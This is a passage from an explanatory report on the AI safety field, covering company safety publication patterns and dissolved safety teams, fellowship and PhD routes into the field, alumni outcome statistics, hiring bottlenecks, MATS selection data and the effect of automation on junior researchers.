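| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False answers and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |

Companies published about twice as much, relative to their size, on false answers and coding errors, which directly affect their products. They published much less on misinformation and medicine. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The counts for companies are small, with only six papers on persuasion and similar behaviour, so a few more papers would change some of these rates a lot.

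A company can publish few papers on a risk and still work on it, for example by training a model to avoid racist answers. *Brainrot* (2026) found that discrimination and hate speech have always been among the main safety concerns in developing generative AI. OpenAI's lack of published work on ethics isn't new. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked keywords in the company's publications and found that safety and risk dominated, while ethics was marginal throughout.

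*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, found that the share of research posts about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. It classified posts by title alone and gave a short post as much weight as a major study. Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company was writing more about its products.

The companies' choices of what to study matter outside the companies because other researchers follow their work closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

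### When companies change their safety teams

Companies pay for safety research that outsiders would struggle to do. The companies have records of how people use their models, reports of safety failures, and the data used to shape a model's behaviour. Independent researchers rarely get any of this, and fewer than 1 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count used evidence from deployed systems. But as Strauss and colleagues point out, a company that publishes evidence of harm may help people who want to sue it.

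A company can also end a research programme faster than a university could remove a tenured professor. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research.

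OpenAI has since closed two smaller teams. The AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI, ended when Brundage left in October 2024. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry, but that doesn't explain why the team couldn't continue under someone else. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, moved the staff to other teams and called the change a routine reorganisation. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI, saying this would bring them closer to its products.

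The companies' explanations are plausible, because a safety researcher on a product team may have more influence over what the company releases. But she may also have less time for problems that won't affect a product for years. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because none of these companies has published how many people and how much computing power it gave to each safety subject before and after the change.

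A team's research can continue after the team is dissolved, especially when rivals want to hire its members. Less than two weeks after his post, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the work he had been doing at OpenAI.

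## Routes into AI safety work and the evidence that they succeed

Leike could go straight from one company's safety research to another's. People with no track record in the field usually start with a course, a part-time project or a fellowship, and can take a year or more to get a paid job.

### From a first course to a fellowship

Introductory courses are the shortest route. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit with more than 10,000 alumni, runs online courses that take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. Most students start with a general course on AI strategy and then specialise. In 2024 it chose students for its alignment course mainly by their answers to three open questions, and slightly preferred professionals to high school students, according to its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. The 2022 version of that course cost its organisers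 £440 per student.

Students rarely finish a course with research to show an employer, so the usual next step is a mentored project. SPAR, a remote programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. It prefers applicants with research experience but also welcomes people from fields such as biology and philosophy. A good project can lead to a published write-up and a reference from the mentor. MATS recommends programmes like this to people who hope to win one of its fellowships.

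MATS is a full-time, 12-week fellowship, held mostly in Berkeley or London. For early 2027, it offers fellows $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects. After tests and written applications, mentors rank the applicants they want. Fellows who do well can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80 percent of those who recently applied got it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Afterwards, fellows typically look for a job at a safety organisation or a frontier company, do independent research on a grant, or return to a PhD.

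Frontier companies now run fellowships too. Like internships for PhD students, these partly help the companies assess potential hires. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on a project proposed by an Anthropic researcher, with about $15,000 a month for computing. They don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 percent of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) began a pilot fellowship in September that runs for nearly five months.

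### PhDs, transfers and later careers

A PhD is the slowest route, taking about six years in the United States, and provides the most research training. A student has to win a place and also find a supervisor who works on safety or will let her work on it.

Engineers who already work at a frontier company can ask to join its safety team. They needn't take a pay cut, and the team's manager can judge them on work their colleagues have seen. This may well be the quickest route for them, but companies don't seem to publish how many take it.

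Mid-career professionals often enter AI safety through policy or operations. Policy employers want people who understand both government and AI, and they may require citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. Operations staff run an organisation's finances, hiring and programmes. An accountant can often move across directly, while someone who will manage a research programme usually has to learn the field first. Employers hire through ordinary job applications. MATS also takes policy professionals as fellows, particularly those with backgrounds in areas such as national security or biosecurity, and it refers experienced applicants to free career advisers such as Successif.

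### How many people work in AI safety

The most detailed recent count, from 2025, found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, of whom roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures are estimates of the safety staff at 68 active technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, based on the organisations' websites. A similar count in 2022 found about 400 people, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search in 2025.

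The count misses safety researchers in university departments and in companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. Even for organisations on the list, the figures are rough. The count lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. At one Cambridge centre, perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people counted worked on risks from highly advanced AI. The total is probably too low. BlueDot gives a figure of "a few thousand people" but doesn't say how it counted them.

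Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) cites this estimate to argue that junior researchers are probably not the field's main shortage. The estimate is also a reason to be careful with older results, because the first few hundred fellows may have found jobs much more easily than the next few thousand will.

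### What the alumni surveys show

In 2024 MATS surveyed everyone who had completed its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46 percent) replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent as independent researchers.

The other 54 percent of alumni could have been doing anything. The share of all alumni working on alignment was

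0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q

where q is the share among those who didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true figure was 36 percent. If half did, it was 63 percent, and if all did, 90 percent. Counting only people with a job or internship, the range runs from 23 to 77 percent.

People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure in 2024 was probably somewhat below 78 percent. It is unlikely to have been close to 36 percent, because many busy people with safety jobs ignore surveys too. MATS now reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2024 it was already looking up where each of its alumni worked, which would largely solve the problem of missing replies, but it does not say how it calculated the 75 percent.

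MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. Its analysts warn that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to answer, and treat the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. The survey is more useful for learning how alumni think MATS helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The last three total 75 mentions, so much of the benefit may come from being easier for employers to find and trust.

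People counted as "working on AI safety" may also not have secure jobs. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed fellows whom MATS had chosen for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But a third of the group were doing independent research, only 6 percent were at technical safety organisations, and 17 percent had not found employment.

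Other programmes publish less. LASR Labs, a London research programme, says in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, puts its figure at 70 percent (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

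Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than a survey, looking up more than 600 people who had listed one of nine fellowships. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that about 80 percent of them worked in AI safety, but the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. If they cover half, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. People who have left the field may well drop the fellowship from their profile, so this method, like the surveys, probably overstates the share. Clay also judged quickly, and partly by eye, who counted as working in safety.

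### What participants would have done anyway

The share of MATS alumni who work on safety reflects both the effect of the training and a selection effect, because MATS picks skilled people who are already committed to the subject, many of whom would have found safety jobs without it. Even if MATS had perfect records and they showed that 75 percent of its alumni worked on safety, that figure would not show how many of them the programme had brought into the field.

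MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they would have done without the program. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 50 percent might have done independent research, 46 percent might have studied on their own and 41 percent might have worked at a technology company, with fellows able to give more than one answer. Seventeen of the 60 fellows also compared their summer at MATS with the alternative, and all 17 thought they would have spent their time less usefully without MATS.

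Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that, without MATS, 24 percent of that winter's fellows expected they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent expected they would have done it with one. So at most 37 percent expected to spend the winter on alignment research anyway. Another 21 percent expected they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 percent that they would have taken classes.

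The difference between that 37 percent and the 78 percent in the alumni survey, about 41 percentage points, doesn't measure the effect of MATS. The two figures mostly come from different cohorts, and the 37 percent covers a single winter. A software engineer who, without MATS, would have stayed in her job that winter might still have moved into safety the next year.

Alumni were more cautious about particular achievements. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but those words cover a wide range of confidence. Ten percent thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. The founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, credit MATS with the organisation's existence, and founding one such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary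 job placements.

Thirty percent of the alumni in that survey would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field by another route. That seems right, but motivated people can still need a mentor, and 72 percent of alumni rated mentorship as at least a significant part of what they gained.

The organisers of the 2022 alignment course tried to estimate how many students entered AI safety because of it. When the course began, 18 of its 342 students were working in the field. Two years later 123 were, an increase of 105. After comparing students' original career plans with what they later did, the organisers estimated that about 20 of the 105 would otherwise have worked on something else. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and the organisers believe the course helped them do so sooner. This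 is the organisers' judgment of their own course, but it suggests that a simple count can greatly overstate how many people a course brings into the field.

### A comparison with rejected applicants

Programmes could estimate their effect much better by comparing applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. If a fellowship accepts everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, for example, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably about equally able and keen. If 60 percent of those just above the line work in safety eighteen months later, and 45 percent of those just below it do, then about 45 percent of those narrowly accepted would have done so anyway, and the fellowship raised their chance by about 15 percentage points.

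Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. In the full version, they fit one line to the results of accepted applicants and another to those of rejected applicants, then measure the jump between the lines at the cut-off. Miserocchi and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared accepted and rejected ICLR authors with close review scores.

Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with past applications. The programmes already have the scores, and a researcher could find most applicants' current jobs and papers online without surveying them. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

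The comparison depends on scores near the cutoff being unreliable, and they seem to be. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had at first looked below average. SPAR also tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and those it rejects can be small.

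Sample size is a bigger problem. A simple comparison needs about 170 people on each side of the admission cut-off to reliably detect a rise from 45 to 60 percent. MATS now takes about 120 fellows at a time, most of whom were not borderline cases, so researchers would have to combine several cohorts or programmes. Each MATS mentor or mentoring team also ranks its own applicants, so there are many cut-offs instead of one. The fairest comparison would be between the last people each mentor accepted and the first people on that mentor's waiting list.

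Some rejected applicants will also join a different fellowship or get into MATS on a later attempt. Their success would make a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants understate MATS's effect relative to no fellowship at all. The comparison would still measure something donors care about, which is how much one more place at MATS adds to a field that already has many fellowships.

None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters checked has published such a comparison, or any other follow-up of rejected applicants. ML4Good, which runs short training camps and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment and promising a comparison group for its next cohort. BlueDot came closest when its staff looked up a few people they had rejected from the 2024 course and concluded that they should probably have accepted some of them. This suggests that its selection was imperfect,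 but a handful of cases can't show whether the course made a difference.

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, replied to the audit that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers faster. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not published the results. He opposes choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and would not accept people they hadn't picked. But a study of past applicants does not need a lottery, and it could measure speed by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to get their first safety job.

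Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a better objection. In a group of 15, the top three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss study, which compares borderline applicants, provides no evidence about the top three. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to decide whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

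### The case for and against a PhD

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, thinks many newcomers undervalue doctorates. Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* is about research leads, who come up with new research ideas, pick the promising ones and supervise others. It takes about five years to become good at this. Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD for most roles in AI safety, and thinks someone who wants to build and run experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

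His main argument is that a PhD student can get faster feedback on research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone finds out about twice a year whether her ideas are any good. A student with an experienced supervisor can propose an idea every week and hear at once whether it looks like a dead end, and why. Companies and non-profits also have experienced researchers, but their junior staff mostly carry out other people's ideas. PhD students usually have several years of funding and more freedom to try their own.

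One critic replied that many PhD programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any other job is better preparation than a PhD under a poor supervisor. Gleave agrees that students should avoid such supervisors, but has seen many people become good researchers under imperfect ones. He thinks a PhD drills students in basics that safety researchers without one often neglect, such as comparing a method with a sensible baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the results vary. He also concedes that admissions may explain much of PhD graduates' skill. A university that admits promising people will produce good researchers even if it teaches them little, and the same problem affects the fellowship figures.

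*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that machine learning and AI safety care little about credentials, and that a good non-profit or company may offer more contact with a manager than a PhD offers with a busy professor. The 2024 MATS survey partly supports this. Only 20 percent of the alumni who replied had a PhD, yet most were working on alignment. But many of them were independent researchers or in junior posts, and Gleave observes that most research leads at companies have PhDs.

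A student can also spend five years on work unrelated to safety. Gleave warns that a PhD by default teaches people to predict whether a project will succeed, but does very little to teach them to judge whether its success would matter. He suggests making up for this with safety workshops, internships and time at a safety research office. A supervisor who already cares about the question would be better still.

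### How soon the research has to be done

A five-year PhD is worth less if transformative AI arrives before the student finishes. Gleave considers a PhD unattractive for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, and much better for someone who expects it in ten, because that leaves about five years to use the training. A commenter objected that people confuse "within ten years" with "in ten years", and argued that if transformative AI could arrive at any time in the next decade, it could arrive next year, so research should start now. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD that tripled the value of someone's research could be worth doing even if it left half as much time for research.

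A simple model shows how large the improvement has to be. Suppose there is the same chance each year that AI will make further safety research too late. A researcher who starts work now produces 1 unit of useful research a year. One who does a five-year PhD produces r units a year during it and q units a year afterwards. Let p be the chance that there are more than five years left. Because the yearly chance is constant, p is also the share of the expected research time that falls after the PhD. The PhD then leads to more research in total if

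p × q + (1 − p) × r > 1

The last two columns of the table give the smallest q that makes the PhD worthwhile.

| Median time left | Chance of more than five years | If the student does no useful research during the PhD | If she works at half the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 |

If AI were certain to arrive in ten years, a student who did no useful research during her PhD would need a q of 2, because she would have half as many years left. If the date is uncertain, with a median of ten years, a q of 1.4 is enough. In this model AI could arrive next year, as the commenter rightly says, but it could also take thirty years, which would give the graduate a long time to use her training.

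Kidd's median estimate is that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a few years. If the median is three years, a threefold improvement in a student's work isn't quite enough to justify a PhD if she does nothing useful during it, but is more than enough if she works on safety throughout. Threefold is a large improvement to expect, because the alternative to a PhD is usually five years of research or engineering experience, which also makes people better at their work. Nobody has measured how much more a PhD adds. The model also values every year of work equally, although early research may be worth more because others can build on it.

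Short timelines also weaken the case for a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* says that if today's methods lead fairly directly to artificial general intelligence, the most relevant research will be on the largest models, which are harder to study at a university. It also recommends checking whether a suitable job is already open before starting a PhD to qualify for it. Its main claim, though, is that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters more than anyone's forecast. That advice is sound if the forecast is ten years, but much less convincing if it is two or three, because even a student who suits her programme perfectly would probably not finish in time.

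Bilal Chughtai argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that starting a PhD doesn't commit a student to six years, because they can leave if a better opportunity comes up. Micah Carroll, for example, is on leave from a Berkeley PhD on AI alignment to work on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. Being able to leave makes a PhD less risky for someone unsure when advanced AI will arrive, particularly if their research is useful from the first year. However, Chughtai warns that leaving can upset an adviser, who may then be less willing to take on the next student interested in safety.

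## Many applicants, few supervisors

Few advisers will take on safety students, and AI safety organisations have few people who can train newcomers. This is why these organisations can report a shortage of people while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. They most want senior researchers who can choose a line of research and supervise others, but most applicants still need supervision.

### What employers and applicants report

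Late in 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. Technical organisations reported that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. They therefore looked for people who could do useful work almost immediately, with little help.

They also preferred people they or trusted colleagues had already worked with. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications, because a bad hire uses up supervision the organisation can't spare. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

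The hardest skill to find was research taste, which means spotting promising questions, keeping projects to a sensible size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. A three-month fellowship may be too short to reveal it, because a fellow can do well by carrying out a mentor's ideas. Some employers wanted longer trials for this reason. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave less time for research.

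A shortage of supervisors wasn't the only constraint on hiring. Some large organisations could have trained more people but had internal caps on staff numbers. Frontier companies mostly had their own engineers build safety measures into products, because people can't learn that work outside these companies.

MATS chose the organisations itself, held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also has an interest in the findings, because its fellowship provides the long periods of observation and trusted references that employers said they wanted. Employers may also find it easier to blame a shortage of senior staff than their own hiring methods.

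A separate set of 25 interviews, published in 2026, gives more of the applicants' side. Eighteen were with professionals trying to move into AI safety, with an average of 15 years' experience, and seven were with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a special-projects post. If each took four hours, the applicants would have spent 2,680 hours in total, well over a year of full-time work.

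One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. But employers also had reasons to be cautious, because some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés, and one organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials.

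Most of the 18 professionals came forward after an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so frustrated people are probably over-represented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. These cases show that such processes exist, but not how common they are.

Several of the professionals thought employers worried too much about hiring the wrong person and too little about leaving a post empty. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of work a month, while a bad one loses the employer one unit a month and leaves after six months. Over two years, immediately hiring someone with a 70 percent chance of being good adds an expected 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 6 = 15 units. If the employer spends the first eight months on selection, it has to be about 95 percent sure of its choice to do as well. A work trial might make it that sure, though an extra interview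 probably wouldn't.

### Why more applicants may not mean faster growth

A simple model shows how supervision capacity limits the growth of a field:

g = (j × p) / T − d

Here g is the yearly growth in the number of senior researchers, j is the number of juniors each senior trains at a time, p is the share of juniors who become senior, T is the number of years training takes, and d is the share of seniors who leave each year.

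In a hypothetical field, 100 senior researchers each train two juniors. Training takes four years, 40 percent of those who finish become senior, and 10 percent of senior researchers leave each year. In the first year, 50 of the 200 juniors finish and 20 of them become senior, while 10 senior researchers leave, so the number of senior researchers grows by 10 percent.

| Change to the invented field | Growth per year |
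|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Each senior trains three juniors | 20% |
| 60 percent of juniors become senior | 20% |
| Training takes three years | 17% |
| Only 5 percent of seniors leave each year | 15% |
| Ten times as many people apply | 10% |

The number of applicants isn't in the formula, so it doesn't affect how fast the field grows. In the first year, 70 places open, 50 because juniors finish and 20 because there are ten extra seniors to train people. If 1,400 people apply, the field rejects 95 percent of them, and if 14,000 apply, it rejects 99.5 percent.

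More applicants could still help in two ways the model leaves out. Seniors might find better juniors in a larger pool, which would raise p, but only if they can tell who is better. Some applicants may also already be senior. If the invented field hired five experienced outsiders a year for every 100 seniors, growth would rise from 10 to 15 percent. Many of the professionals interviewed in 2026 hoped to enter this way, though years of managing people in government or business don't prepare someone to supervise technical research.

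Real programmes don't fit the model perfectly. MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors for its summer 2025 programme but ran it with 57. It may have lacked the money to house and pay more fellows, or thought some of the mentors unsuitable. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants but still take fewer people than they have room for. A lack of supervisors can't explain those empty places, so selectors must have doubted the remaining applicants, rightly or wrongly.

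Supervision capacity also varies widely between senior researchers. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Research managers can increase this capacity. At MATS, they meet most fellows every week to help with plans and obstacles, while mentors promise at least an hour a week. Żurek finds that research managers are especially hard to hire, even though they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

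### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed public data on selection come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May. Its author evidently had access to applicants' records, but MATS does not appear to have publicly confirmed the analysis. The figures do agree with MATS's own. The analysis counts 126 offers, or 5.7 percent of applicants, while MATS planned for 120 fellows and says it usually selects 4 to 7 percent.

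The stages appear in the part called *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview by mentors | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first screened the applications, then graded the remaining ones against set criteria. For people who wanted to run experiments on AI models, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. These applicants were 638 of the 804 who reached the last stage, where applicants chose the mentors they wanted to work with.

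Mentors ranked 63 people who went on a waiting list because there were no places for them. MATS could therefore have made 50 percent more offers, all to people its mentors wanted. The number of suitable applicants may be higher, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank twenty people.

The data also support what employers told MATS about references. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. But people with such referees have usually worked in the field, so the reference itself may explain only part of the gap. Among applicants for experimental work who reached the last stage, having such a referee was only slightly better than chance at predicting whom mentors would rank.

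### How well selection predicts performance

MATS asked mentors in earlier programmes to rate their fellows' skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with the fellows' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test they took when applying. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also compares the ratings with other application data, such as education and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for publications and research independence.

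| Cohort | Chance that a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and mentor's rating | Variation in ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

CodeSignal scores predicted who got in, but not whom mentors rated highly. In the first column, a useless test would give 50 percent, and the scores did better than that. The correlations with mentor ratings each cover only 57 to 71 fellows. Combined, they come to about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14.

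The last column probably overstates how well the application data explain the ratings. For cohort 8, the analysis used at least seven pieces of information to explain the ratings of 67 fellows. Seven random numbers would appear to explain about 11 percent of the variation in a group that small. For cohort 7, which had fewer kinds of data, the 8 percent is barely better than chance.

Factors other than poor selection could also explain these weak results. Mentors' ratings on the four scales mostly moved together, as if each mentor had formed a single overall impression of the fellow, and one mentor may give a 7 where another would give an 8. The fellow's project and relationship with the mentor also matter, and an application form can't record either in advance.

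Range restriction is another reason. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, who differed from one another less than the applicants did. Suppose 400 applicants fall into four equal groups, and mentors would give them these ratings:

| | Good research judgement | Poor research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Codes well** | 9 | 7 |
| **Codes badly** | 7 | 5 |

Among all 400 applicants, good coders average 8 and bad coders 6. If the fellowship rejects only the group with neither skill, the good coders still average 8 but the remaining bad coders average 7, so the gap halves. If the people with both skills then take jobs at frontier companies, both remaining groups average 7. The coding test now predicts nothing among the fellows, even though coding well still adds two points for everyone.

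When a programme selects people by test score alone, statisticians can calculate how much the correlation shrinks:

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among admitted applicants, and u is the spread of admitted applicants' scores divided by the spread of all applicants' scores. If r is 0.4 and admission halves the spread, r′ is 0.21.

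Another part of the analysis, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, has the same difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers who mentor jointly at MATS set a five-hour engineering task, which 87 applicants completed. Their application scores correlated at just 0.05 with their results on the task. But all 87 had already passed several stages of selection, and the margin of error was about ±0.2.

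So a coding test may still help screen out people who can't program, even if it can't help mentors choose among the rest. The analysis recommended giving CodeSignal little or no role in future. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS still gives some applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, alongside a test of research taste. Using the coding assessment as a minimum standard would fit the evidence better than ranking people by it.

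There is little sign so far that a larger applicant pool has produced better fellows. MATS received 878 completed applications for cohort 7 and 1,296 for cohort 9, yet *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. The programme also grew, which may have offset any gain from the larger pool. Mentors may also rate fellows relative to their peers, which would hide an improvement.

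### Too many researchers, too few managers?

Many people who run AI safety programmes believe the field trains too many researchers and too few managers, founders, operations staff and policy specialists. Two organisations launching a programme for such roles counted about 300 people a year finishing seven or so non-research fellowships, compared with roughly seven or eight times as many finishing research fellowships. They say a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for one of the other roles often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements.

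Employers partly create the shortage by requiring a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Someone from outside the field would usually gain both through a fellowship, but most fellowships select for research ability, so an excellent organiser who is only a good researcher may never get in. Employers later fill management jobs with former researchers, who may be better at research than at management.

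Job adverts partly support this argument. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security posts listed by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Employers wanted research skills most often, but 57 percent of adverts didn't list research among the main skills. Of the 349 leadership posts, 52 percent called for management skills and only 8.6 percent for research. At frontier companies and other large AI developers, information security was the most common skill, listed in 49 percent of adverts.

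Job adverts show what employers want, but not how hard it is to find. Many senior posts never appear on public job boards, and employers may not list technical knowledge as a requirement for a director because they take it for granted. Żurek also found only anecdotal evidence that AI safety has too few founders.

In reply to this argument, one experienced hiring manager said they would choose a researcher who had done MATS and become a research manager over a technology-company manager with an MBA who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. Researchers can learn to manage on the job, but a manager without a technical background can't easily learn enough to set research priorities. That is a good reason to promote researchers to lead research teams, but a much weaker reason to have them run finance, events or hiring.

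Another reply is that employers are reluctant to let novices practise operations work, because a beginner who mishandles payroll or a conference can harm the whole organisation, whereas a beginner's failed research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. MATS's interviewees said that policy staff mainly lacked first-hand experience of government, which people get more from a placement in a congressional office or an agency than from another research project.

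The case for more training therefore looks strongest for operations and programme managers, especially if employers agree to supervise them. They could also relieve the shortage of research supervisors, because senior researchers would have more time for juniors if they didn't have to organise hiring. In autumn 2026 MATS ran its first track for founders and field-builders (people who recruit and train others for the field).

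### Automation and junior researchers

AI systems now do much of the work that senior researchers used to give to juniors. Some frontier company teams told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got more out of these tools because they recognised badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that someone then had to rewrite.

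Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can judge what is worth doing and direct AI systems. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the forecasts in its similar 2024 report were. Evidence from other kinds of work also suggests that AI helps the least experienced most, so the advantage of senior engineers may not last.

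Professors face a similar choice. In *Why I may 'hire' AI instead of a graduate student*, an essay in *Science*, Ariel Rosenfeld writes that students are invaluable in the long run, but "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge*, a reply by someone who knew Rosenfeld early in his career, points out that he would have looked like a bad investment then by the same standard. It blames universities for rewarding quick publications and argues that they should give credit for mentoring.

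A student can lose training even if she keeps her place. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who use an AI system to try out an idea in minutes, when a student might have taken a week or a month. The student then misses the experience of turning a vague idea into a solvable problem.

Automation could also create junior posts, at least for a while. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader supplies judgement while other people, or AI, carry out the work. Cheaper AI leads the laboratory to take on more work, which creates jobs, but AI also does a larger share of that work, which removes them. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the team starts to shrink once AI's share of the tasks reaches

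s = (β − r) / (β × (1 − r))

Here β measures how strongly output responds to extra work as opposed to better judgement, and r is the cost of using AI for a task relative to a person. With Fourie's benchmark values, β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the turning point is 93 percent. The same equations give the size of the team, leaving out its leader:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Team size relative to no AI |
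|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 times |
| 93% | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | No team |

At the peak, this laboratory does 88 times as much work as before under the same leader. In the model, a leader can spread her attention over any number of projects, though each gets less of it. Real supervisors would probably run out of time much earlier, so teams might stop growing long before AI does 93 percent of the tasks.

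Fourie found no detectable change in team size through 2025 in a sample of 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints. The data ended too early for a fair test, because only 20 percent of quantitative social scientists surveyed in early 2026 used coding agents regularly, and the surge in use had begun in late December. Fourie expects team size in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science to peak in about 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, or 2028 if adoption lags.

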